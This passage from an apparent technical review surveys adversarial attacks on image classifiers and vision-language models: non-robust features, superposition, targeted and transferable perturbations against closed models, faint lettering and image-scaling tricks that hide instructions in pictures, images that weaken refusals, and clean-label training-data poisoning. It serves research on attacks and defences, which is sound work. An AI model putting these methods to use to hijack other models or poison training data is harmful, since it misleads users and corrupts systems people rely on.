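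Suppose the first coordinate is 3 in the cover image and −6 in the secret, and K₁ is 450, the value the researchers used. The last coordinate of the stego image is then (−6 − 3)/450 = −0.02, which is too small to notice. The decoder computes 3 + 450 × (−0.02) = −6. An ordinary picture has almost nothing in its last coordinates to amplify. Even with 1,024 pairs, the layer barely affected an ordinary picture, and the picture decoded from the stego image was indistinguishable from the secret one.

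If someone puts this layer in front of a classifier, the classifier receives and labels the secret picture. The small change to the pixels is then both a hidden message and a targeted perturbation.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

In the tilting account, the directions that an attacker uses play no part in classifying natural pictures. By contrast, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks rely on these directions because the directions contain patterns that do predict the label, even though people can't see them.

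They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is 0. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

If a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.5 and a permitted change can shift that agreement by 0.8, an attacker can bring the average down to −0.3. The feature is therefore useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn such features along with robust ones.

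To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training picture in CIFAR-10, either at random or by a fixed rule, and computed a small perturbation that made a standard network give that label. They put the altered pictures, with their new labels, into a new training set. To a person, this set looks like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer and broader classes than the full ImageNet.

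| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a label fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 right. The fixed rule is a harder test, because if every training picture of a cat is labeled "deer", a network that learned from the visible content would label the cats in the test set as deer and get almost nothing right. The second network must therefore have learned something true about clean photographs from the perturbations. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned those quirks and done badly on the test set.

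Features in the data would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on pictures perturbed against a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also the ones the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports the reverse experiment. The researchers took unrelated photographs and adjusted each one until an attack-resistant network responded to it internally as it did to a certain training picture. The new pictures should then contain mainly robust features, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way became somewhat resistant to attack.

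### Objections and replies

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two researchers who were sceptical at first reproduced the mislabelled-pictures experiment with their own code, though both also found complications.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. When the new labels are random, no visible feature predicts them, so even a faint trace gives the network something to learn. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features. Trained on the random-label pictures, it reached 23.5% on the clean CIFAR-10 test, so leakage explains part of the random-label result. Trained on the fixed-rule pictures, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the visible features in those pictures strongly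 predict the wrong label and a faint trace can't outweigh them. Ilyas and colleagues had included the fixed rule for this reason.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that contain no useful features. The attack pushes one network towards the target label while pushing ten others, trained on the same task, towards the correct one. With perturbations limited to 8 levels, it reached the target 98.6% of the time on the attacked network but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. Standard PGD reached it 99.6% of the time on the attacked network and 52.1% on the new one. A network trained on pictures perturbed in Nakkiran's way, with labels shifted by the fixed rule, classified only 2.5% of clean photographs correctly.

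Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no fragile features. Each picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every picture after a change of 0.01. The ResNet18 was still robust after a single pass through the data.

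Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept both results in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing a network's bugs will not eliminate the problem. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transfer to other networks nor teach networks trained on them, as expected if useful features cause transfer. They also report that when they trained networks on their own fixed-rule pictures, the networks relied more on the invisible features than the visible ones. That preference depends on the set-up. In Nakkiran's replication with standard PGD and a budget of 8 levels, the network matched the correct labels of clean photographs 23.7% of the time and the shifted labels 40.4% of the time, so it had learned more from the visible content.

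In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether a perturbation changed their answers too. If it did, they took it to have altered features of the data. If it fooled only the attacked network, they counted it as a bug. When the allowed change was very small, a sizeable share of successful perturbations were bugs, while at larger sizes most altered features. The bugs were also easy to disrupt. When they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, the correct label came back 86% of the time for perturbations built not to transfer to other networks, while ordinary targeted perturbations kept their target label 95% of the time.

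Crawford and colleagues also repeated the reverse experiment with a budget of 8 levels. Ordinary training on the "robust" pictures gave 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. The team found that the "robust" pictures still contained non-robust features. Researchers also dispute how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard than accuracy on one task, requiring that a network can learn good general representations from these features alone, and concludes that they do not meet it.

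### More features than dimensions

Since 2025, several groups have also looked for an explanation in how networks store information. Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, and research on the insides of networks suggests that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. In ResNet-18 the last list has 512 numbers, so at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but an ImageNet classifier has to tell a thousand labels apart. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition.

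Overlap has little effect on ordinary pictures because each picture activates only a few features. Suppose the direction for "ostrich" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. A picture that activates three of these at full strength adds 0.15 to the reading for "ostrich". But many small effects can also add up inside the network. A perturbation that activates all 200 at a tenth of full strength adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real ostrich does.

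Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They worked mostly with very small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rare in the training data. Across 30 networks, the number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability to the attack. Training on adversarial examples made the networks store fewer features and roughly halved the average overlap between features in the networks they compared.

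Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. These did better on attack-resistant versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could not test directly whether it makes the network vulnerable to attacks.

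Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived what the best attack should look like. In a linear network that compresses its input with a matrix W before reading off the labels, the most effective change within an L2 budget is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where wₜ and wₛ are the directions for the target label and the current one. Each input moves according to how much its own direction overlaps with the difference between the two. The attack therefore also alters evidence for labels that have nothing to do with either. Perturbations found by PGD matched this prediction closely. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 labels in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 labels in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as labels, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

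The same small networks may explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations among the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had only 2 dimensions for the ten labels of CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted well how a perturbation would affect the labels not involved in the attack (a correlation of 0.89). With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Without the narrow layer, it was 0.14 under a weak penalty on large weights and 0.79 under a strong one, which made the network use fewer dimensions. A penalty that reduces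 tilting in a linear classifier may therefore increase crowding in a deep network.

Low correlations in the networks with more room also limit the theory, at least for the last layer. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the CIFAR-10 transformers stayed about equally easy to attack while their accuracy varied. If crowding in the last layer were the main cause, more room should have made them harder to fool. Crowding in earlier layers could still matter. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with spare capacity.

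*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested another prediction, that training on adversarial examples should always reduce superposition. The training did reduce it when the task was hard for the size of the network, but when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, the number of features grew. This is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, in which a network can become robust only by storing fewer features.

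### Do people respond to the same patterns?

If perturbations exploit only accidents inside a network, they should mean nothing to people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* describes experiments in which people reliably predicted the label a machine would give to several kinds of image, including patterns that look like television static, altered digits and photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this means. Agreement with the machine varied widely across people and images, and much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial cues, helped by a short list of possible answers. In five further experiments that controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

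In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether people respond to image changes they barely notice, which is a different task from guessing a machine's label for a strange-looking image. They used subtle perturbations of natural photographs, of the kind that makes a network call an elephant a clock. People's choices shifted slightly toward the network's answer. The shift is far too small to make anyone mistake an elephant for a clock, but a pattern that worked only because of one network's particular weights would not produce it. The result fits better with the view of Ilyas and colleagues that some perturbations alter real features of the data, although people evidently rely on those features much less than networks do.

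## Steering models that describe images or answer questions about them

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question or request and answers in text, rather than picking from a list of labels as a classifier does. An attacker can therefore try to make it write a particular sentence or describe something that isn't there. Most of the attacks use projected gradient descent or a close relative, as attacks on classifiers do, but they optimise different quantities.

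### From picture to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and uses the embeddings so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes how such a model takes in a picture. An image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, and a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them alongside the question.

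Most encoders cut the picture into square patches and produce one embedding for each. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 picture becomes 14 × 14 = 196 embeddings. Some projectors reduce this number. The Q-Former always outputs 32 embeddings, each of which can draw on different parts of the picture. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the Q-Former for its attack.

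An attacker can change text only by replacing whole tokens, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". In an image, the attacker can change a colour value by a single level, and the gradient of the answer's probability shows which way to change it. Zhu (2025) also points out, in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, that an embedding computed for text must be rounded to that of an existing token, while an image can produce embeddings that match no word.

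### Choosing the sentence or choosing the content

Let q be the user's question and y₁, …, y_N the tokens of the sentence that the attacker wants. The first objective is to

minimise over δ: Σₜ −log P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

To compute the probability of the third token, the program supplies the first two from the target sentence, even if the model would have generated different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and it lets the program compute the probabilities of all the target tokens at once. Without it, the gradient would have to pass through the tokens the model generates, one after another. The attack on PaliGemma 2 that raised "go" above "stop" had a one-word target.

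Longer targets are harder to achieve. If the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, a target of eight tokens, each with a probability of 90%, appears in full only 43% of the time. If each has a probability of 99%, the full target appears 92% of the time. If the model always writes the most probable token, each target token only has to be more probable than any other token at its position.

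The second objective leaves the language model out:

maximise over δ: cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is the image encoder, and cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The attacker picks a target picture and tries to make the altered picture produce the same embedding. The target can also be text if the encoder is CLIP, which is widely used and trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that earlier work had better results with target pictures.

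This objective takes little compute to optimize, because the encoder held only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random with target photographs, and a separate language model judged whether the new description matched the target. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels, the attack succeeded on 41% of pairs for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. In one successful case, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance. Raising the limit to 51 levels, which allows plainly visible noise, increased the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 25% but did not help against Phi-3.5-Vision. When any wrong description counted as a success, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model with the 13-level limit.

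The embedding objective changes what the picture seems to show but doesn't determine the model's exact wording. It also tends to change everything in the picture at once. Cao and colleagues made a narrower attack using the Q-Former's separate outputs. Their method pulls the outputs towards a target text but keeps those unrelated to the target close to their original values. In their example, the attacked model gives the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat but describes the road conditions as before.

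### One picture, many questions

The sentence objective contains the question q, but an attacker who posts a picture online doesn't know what people will ask about it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, measured how much this matters on open-weight models. They allowed changes of up to 16 levels and used five target replies, including "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." They counted an attack as successful only if the reply matched the target character for character.

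| Model and attack | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5, ordinary PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5, Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

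The improvement comes from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. When ordinary PGD succeeded, some of the middle layers gave more weight to the image than to the question. The pattern survived a change of question in the cases where the attack kept working and broke down where it failed. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the sentence objective:

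Σ max( 0, r − A_image / A_text )²,

where A_image and A_text are the average weights that a token of the reply gives to the image tokens and to the question's tokens. They set r to 1.5. A ratio of 1.2 then costs 0.3² = 0.09, and a ratio above 1.5 costs nothing. In a test on InternVL-2.5 with a single target reply, removing this penalty cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%.

A picture that makes a model give the same reply to every question works like a crude hidden instruction. With the target "No, there is nothing in the image", Attention Hijacking produced that reply to 95.6% of questions not used in the optimisation, compared with 39.6% for PGD. Another version delayed the end of the reply, so that the model wrote up to the 10,000-token limit on the question used in the optimisation and gave longer replies to new questions than under other attacks.

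For a more flexible instruction, the attacker needs many prompts, each with its own reply:

minimise over the image: Σₙ −log P( replyₙ | promptₙ, image ).

If all the replies were in French, the image would ideally have the same effect as the instruction "answer in French", even for prompts outside the collection. Researchers have used the same formula to make images that weaken a model's refusals.

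### Borrowed encoders

Outsiders can't access the gradients of closed models such as GPT and Claude, so an attacker must compute the perturbation on surrogate models. Early attempts often failed. Li and colleagues examined the failures of three earlier attacks and found that the perturbations resembled evenly spread noise. Many of the closed models' replies were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", so the models had detected something unusual but had not recognised the target.

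At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture or a crop of the target. Each large region therefore has to resemble the target by itself. The middle of the picture appears in most crops and accumulates the features they share, while the edges accumulate more varied details. Matching whole pictures instead of crops brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogate models but transferred worst to other models, which suggests that the perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates.

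M-Attack also averages over three versions of CLIP. Encoders with small patches add fine detail to the perturbation, and those with larger patches preserve the overall shape. Using a single encoder reduced success by about 40%.

In the main test, Li and colleagues used 100 pictures and changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Each closed model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. With a success threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In further tests, it succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

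The criterion for success was lenient. The researchers labelled each target with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least half of them in 54% of cases and all of them in 13%. Smaller changes to the image succeeded less often. At 8 levels, the success rate was still 82% on GPT-4o but fell to 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4 levels, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

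Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1. Li and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text and use the same vision components as the ordinary versions. If so, their reasoning starts from a misread picture.

### Better transfer in 2026

Most successors still match a target picture but improve the match. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients differed sharply from step to step. When two crops overlapped by less than 80%, the cosine similarity of their gradients was under 0.1. The encoder cuts each crop along a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

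Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops before each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance σ² and the errors of different crops have an average correlation ρ, the average over K crops has a variance of at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.05, this is 0.145σ², about a seventh of the original. The method also replaces harsh cropping of the target with mild alterations to the target and a few similar pictures. In the researchers' tests, these and other changes raised the success rate from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

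Other attacks compare more than one embedding per picture. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a coarse version of the target, sharpen it in stages, and also match the encoders' intermediate layers. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) group the patches of each picture into ten clusters and match similar clusters, giving less weight to those without a good counterpart. They also vary the brightness and colour balance during the optimisation, much as Athalye and colleagues did to account for the camera.

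Jia and colleagues compared several attacks under the same conditions: 1,000 pairs of pictures, a limit of 16 levels, five surrogate encoders and a request for a description of at most 25 words. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity at 0.5 or higher. A dash marks a combination they did not run.

| Closed model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
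| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 68.1% when Wang, Ma and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. In the same test, it reached 23.0% on GPT-5.4, 44.2% on Claude 4.6 and 52.7% on Claude 4.7. Both Claude figures are higher than the 29% that Li and colleagues reported for Claude 3.5 with a less strict threshold. For this attack, later GPT models were harder to fool, while later Claude models seem to have been easier. The newer attack by Wang, Ma and colleagues reached 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

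The limit of 16 levels in these tests is twice the common budget for colour photographs, and the altered pictures were only 224 by 224 pixels. An attack counted as a success if the description had roughly the right subject, so none of these rates shows that an attacker can make a closed model write a chosen sentence.

### Where transfer fails

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, applied the formula for flexible hidden instructions to more than 40 open models. An image optimised on one model always worked on that model, including with prompts not used in the optimisation, but not on any other, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Optimising an image on eight models at once took about as many steps as on one, and the image worked on all eight but no others.

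They found partial transfer only between closely related models. When two models started from the same weights and one trained on some additional data, the image raised the rate of intended replies on the model that was not attacked from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked one. The effect also faded when the attacked model itself was trained further. An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as possible on that target, except when the target's projector had first gone through a separate round of training. No image transferred to that model, even one optimised on all eight. The researchers stress that they do not claim transfer attacks are impossible.

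The results probably differ from M-Attack's because the attacks try to change different things. Encoders trained on similar pictures have to detect some of the same content in an image, so a perturbation that adds features of a dog can work on many of them. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that shared features cause transfer. An image that must control whole replies also has to work through a particular projector and language model, where two models can represent the same content quite differently. But the experiments differ in other ways too, so they can't isolate the objective as the cause.

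Matching embeddings does not guarantee transfer either. Zhu attacked Llava-Next-72B through a smaller model with the same encoder, moving the embedding of each pet photograph towards the average embedding of another breed. When pixel values could change by at most 16 levels, the large model named the target breed in at most 11.8% of cases. This test may have been harder than most transfer tests, because the pictures were larger and telling two dog breeds apart takes finer detail than telling unrelated objects apart. The attack also matched whole pictures on a single encoder, which had worked badly for Li and colleagues.

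*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests whether perturbed images computed on open models can get agents that act on pictures or screenshots past price limits. Images computed on a single open model succeeded against GPT-4o in 13% or 16% of cases, depending on which open model was used. Using two open models together raised this to 41%, but using four raised it only to 45%. In a preliminary test on encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP model, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, which suggests that the attack partly depends on how CLIP arranges its embeddings.

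### Using only the replies

An attacker can also do without surrogates and learn from the closed model's answers. Since the answers are text, the attacker needs some way of telling whether a small change to the picture has helped. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, use a separate text encoder to measure how close each reply is to the target text. Their attack, HardPatch, has three steps:

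1. Divide the picture into 49 squares, blank out each in turn, and rank the squares by how much the reply changes.
2. Fill the most sensitive square with random noise.
3. Try random variations Δₖ of the noise, and move it in the average direction of those that bring the reply closer to the target.

If the result isn't close enough, the attack adds the next square, up to four in all, or about 8% of the picture. On four open models, with "Unknown" as the target text, the average similarity between reply and target rose from 0.37–0.52 for unaltered pictures to 0.80–0.88. On the closed models GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, it reached 0.76 and 0.77. These averages can't be read as success rates, since even an unrelated reply scores around 0.45.

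Ai and colleagues report that their method takes 100 to 300 queries, which seems low for the settings they describe. Ranking 49 squares and trying one round of 200 variations takes about 249 queries, and they allow up to 100 such rounds per square.

Some attacks described as needing only a model's replies require more access. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, Fang, Fang and Wang (2026) combine a single perturbation for all pictures with a change to the prompt. They make this change to the embeddings inside the model, which a user of a closed service can't reach.

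A model's replies can also guide a transfer attack, as in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026). In its examples, the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all described an altered image of a panda as a dog. When an image of a bird was altered towards a pair of scissors, the descriptions changed only partly, mentioning metallic or scissor-like features.

### Faint lettering

A much simpler way to influence a model is to write the instruction into the picture. Zhu's method looks for a patch of nearly uniform colour, such as plain sky, and shifts the pixels that form the letters by the full perturbation budget. The text is faint enough for people to miss, but a model that reads text in images may pick it up. The method requires no gradients or surrogate model.

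Zhu tested this on Llava-Next-72B with 500 photographs of cats and dogs, asking the model to choose each animal's breed from four options. Without an attack, the model chose correctly 91.0% of the time. The hidden text was an instruction to give one particular wrong answer. For comparison, Zhu computed perturbations on the smaller model, using either the sentence objective or the embedding objective. The table gives the best result of each kind.

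| Largest change | Faint lettering | Computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 levels | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32 levels | 76.6% | 12.6% |

### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Image-scaling attacks hide text even from someone who examines the original closely. Many systems shrink large pictures before encoding them, and the simplest way is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. Reducing a picture this way from 2,688 to 672 pixels on each side keeps one pixel from every block of 16.

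Suppose an attacker darkens pixels by 96 levels wherever a letter should appear, but only the pixels that will survive downscaling. In the full-size image, each affected block becomes 96/16 = 6 levels darker on average, which looks like faint speckle at most. In the small image, the letters are 96 levels darker than their surroundings and easy to read.

If the software averages all 16 pixels instead, the trick fails because the average must fall by 96 levels, which makes the letters visible in the original too. Common methods between these extremes average only a few neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can still hide some of the change. The attacker has to know how the software shrinks pictures, but not the model's weights. Most pixels stay the same, but the change is large by the L∞ norm and would exceed the usual limits for adversarial perturbations.

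### Why compute a perturbation at all?

An attacker who can put text in a picture seems to have little need for gradients and surrogate encoders. Zhu's results support this for large models. Adding text takes far less computing, and it did better at every budget.

Steering a model with text in an image works only if the model follows the text as an instruction. In a preliminary test, Zhu wrote instructions in clearly visible letters across a picture of a tiger. All the models could read the text, but the smaller ones, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, did not follow it. Llava-Next-72B followed an instruction to say "Hello" but not one to act as if the tiger were a cat. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both. An attacker who doesn't know which model will process the picture therefore can't be sure that a given text will work.

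A developer can also search pictures for text, or train a model to treat any text in them as part of the scene rather than as a command. These defenses don't help against a perturbation that changes the content the model perceives, because it contains no command to find or ignore. When Granite-Vision called the tank an ambulance, it was still answering the user's question, but from misleading embeddings.

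Zhu's comparison also used perturbations from a surrogate, because computing gradients through a model with 72 billion parameters took too much computation. With full access to smaller models and the same limit of 16 levels, Wang, Liu and colleagues got the models to produce the exact target sentence 88% to 98% of the time on the original question. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an attacker with the model's weights clearly has more options than lettering. For a large closed model that follows written instructions, lettering takes less computation than a perturbation.

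## Altering training data so that a model misreads a chosen input

The attacks described so far change the image that the model receives. An attacker who can't change that image may still be able to change the images the model learns from. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker slightly alters a few training images, which a person then checks and labels correctly. The trained system passes its tests but wrongly labels one particular bag as safe, even though nobody has altered the image of that bag.

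### A training run inside the attacker's problem

Call the picture that the attacker wants the model to misread x*, and the label it should get t. The attacker may change P of the N training pictures and tries to

- minimise J(θ(Δ), x*, t) over the changes Δ,
- where θ(Δ) are the weights that minimise (1/N) Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ),
- subject to ‖Δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε, with Δᵢ = 0 for the other N − P pictures.

The second line describes the victim's training run. The first line is the attacker's goal, which depends on a network that hasn't been trained yet when the attacker chooses Δ. The labels yᵢ stay correct, so this is clean-label poisoning. Without that restriction, the attacker could simply add x* to the training set with the label t.

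An attack on a trained network needs one gradient per step. For poisoning training data, an exact gradient would have to pass through every weight update of the victim's training. MetaPoison, an earlier method, followed only a few updates at a time, but on 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that this took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

Much simpler versions of the problem are also hard. Suppose the attacker can only flip labels and the victim uses a linear classifier. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips can change one prediction is NP-complete. Most researchers believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks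 Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, wrote the whole training run of a model with one linear layer as a single optimisation problem and gave it to an exact solver. With 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when the attacker flipped at most five labels.

Practical attacks on deep networks therefore replace the training run with something cheaper.

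### Estimating the influence of one picture

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a small change to a training picture z would affect the loss on x* after retraining. Up to a constant factor, the effect is

−∇θJ(x*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ₓ∇θJ(z),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. From right to left, the last factor describes how changing z's pixels changes its pull on the weights. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a movement of the weights, and the first factor converts the movement into a change in the loss on x*. The attack takes signed steps on z, as an ordinary perturbation does, and retrains the model after each one.

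They tested it on Inception v3, training only the last layer, with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The network correctly classified 591 of 600 test photographs. Altering a single training picture, chosen separately for each test photograph, flipped 57% of these correct answers. Altering two pictures flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one of the answers. The changes were so small that saving an altered picture as an ordinary file, which rounds colour values to 8 bits, would restore the original.

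The attack moved training pictures in directions of low variation, and the model then overfitted in those directions. Tanay and Griffin described this effect as boundary tilting, but here an attacker causes it by altering the data. Ambiguous pictures worked best. Altering one training photograph that showed both a dog and a fish changed the network's answer on 16 of 30 photographs of the first author's dog. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data.

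### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided retraining during the attack. They took a base picture b that already had the label t and computed the poisoned picture

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²,

where f gives the activity of the network's last hidden layer. The first term moves p close to x* in this feature space, and the second keeps it looking like b. Attacks on vision-language models use much the same objective when they match the embedding of a target picture. In this case, though, the altered picture goes into the training set, with a label that is correct to the eye.

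Suppose b is a frog and x* an airplane. Before retraining, the network would call p an airplane. Training then has to put p on the frogs' side of the boundary, and x* lies right next to it:

```
Without p in the data         With p in the data

 F  F   |     A  A             F  F   \     A  A
  F  F  |     A  A              F  F    \   A  A
 F  F   |      A A             F  F       \  A A
  F     | p x*                  F       p x* \
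```

F stands for ordinary frogs and A for ordinary airplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes the same process with several poisoned frogs around the airplane.

On the task with dogs and fish, again with only the last layer trained, the model misread each of 1,099 test photographs when one of its 1,801 training pictures was poisoned to target that photograph. The boundary between the two classes turned by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other photographs fell by 0.2 percentage points. The attack still succeeded every time when no colour value could change by more than 2 levels. However, this task was unusually favourable to the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 pictures and could always fit the poisoned one.

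A single poisoned picture failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers. The boundary hardly moved, but training corrected the weakness in the earlier layers that had put p in the wrong place. As a result, p moved back among the frogs, and x* stayed with the airplanes.

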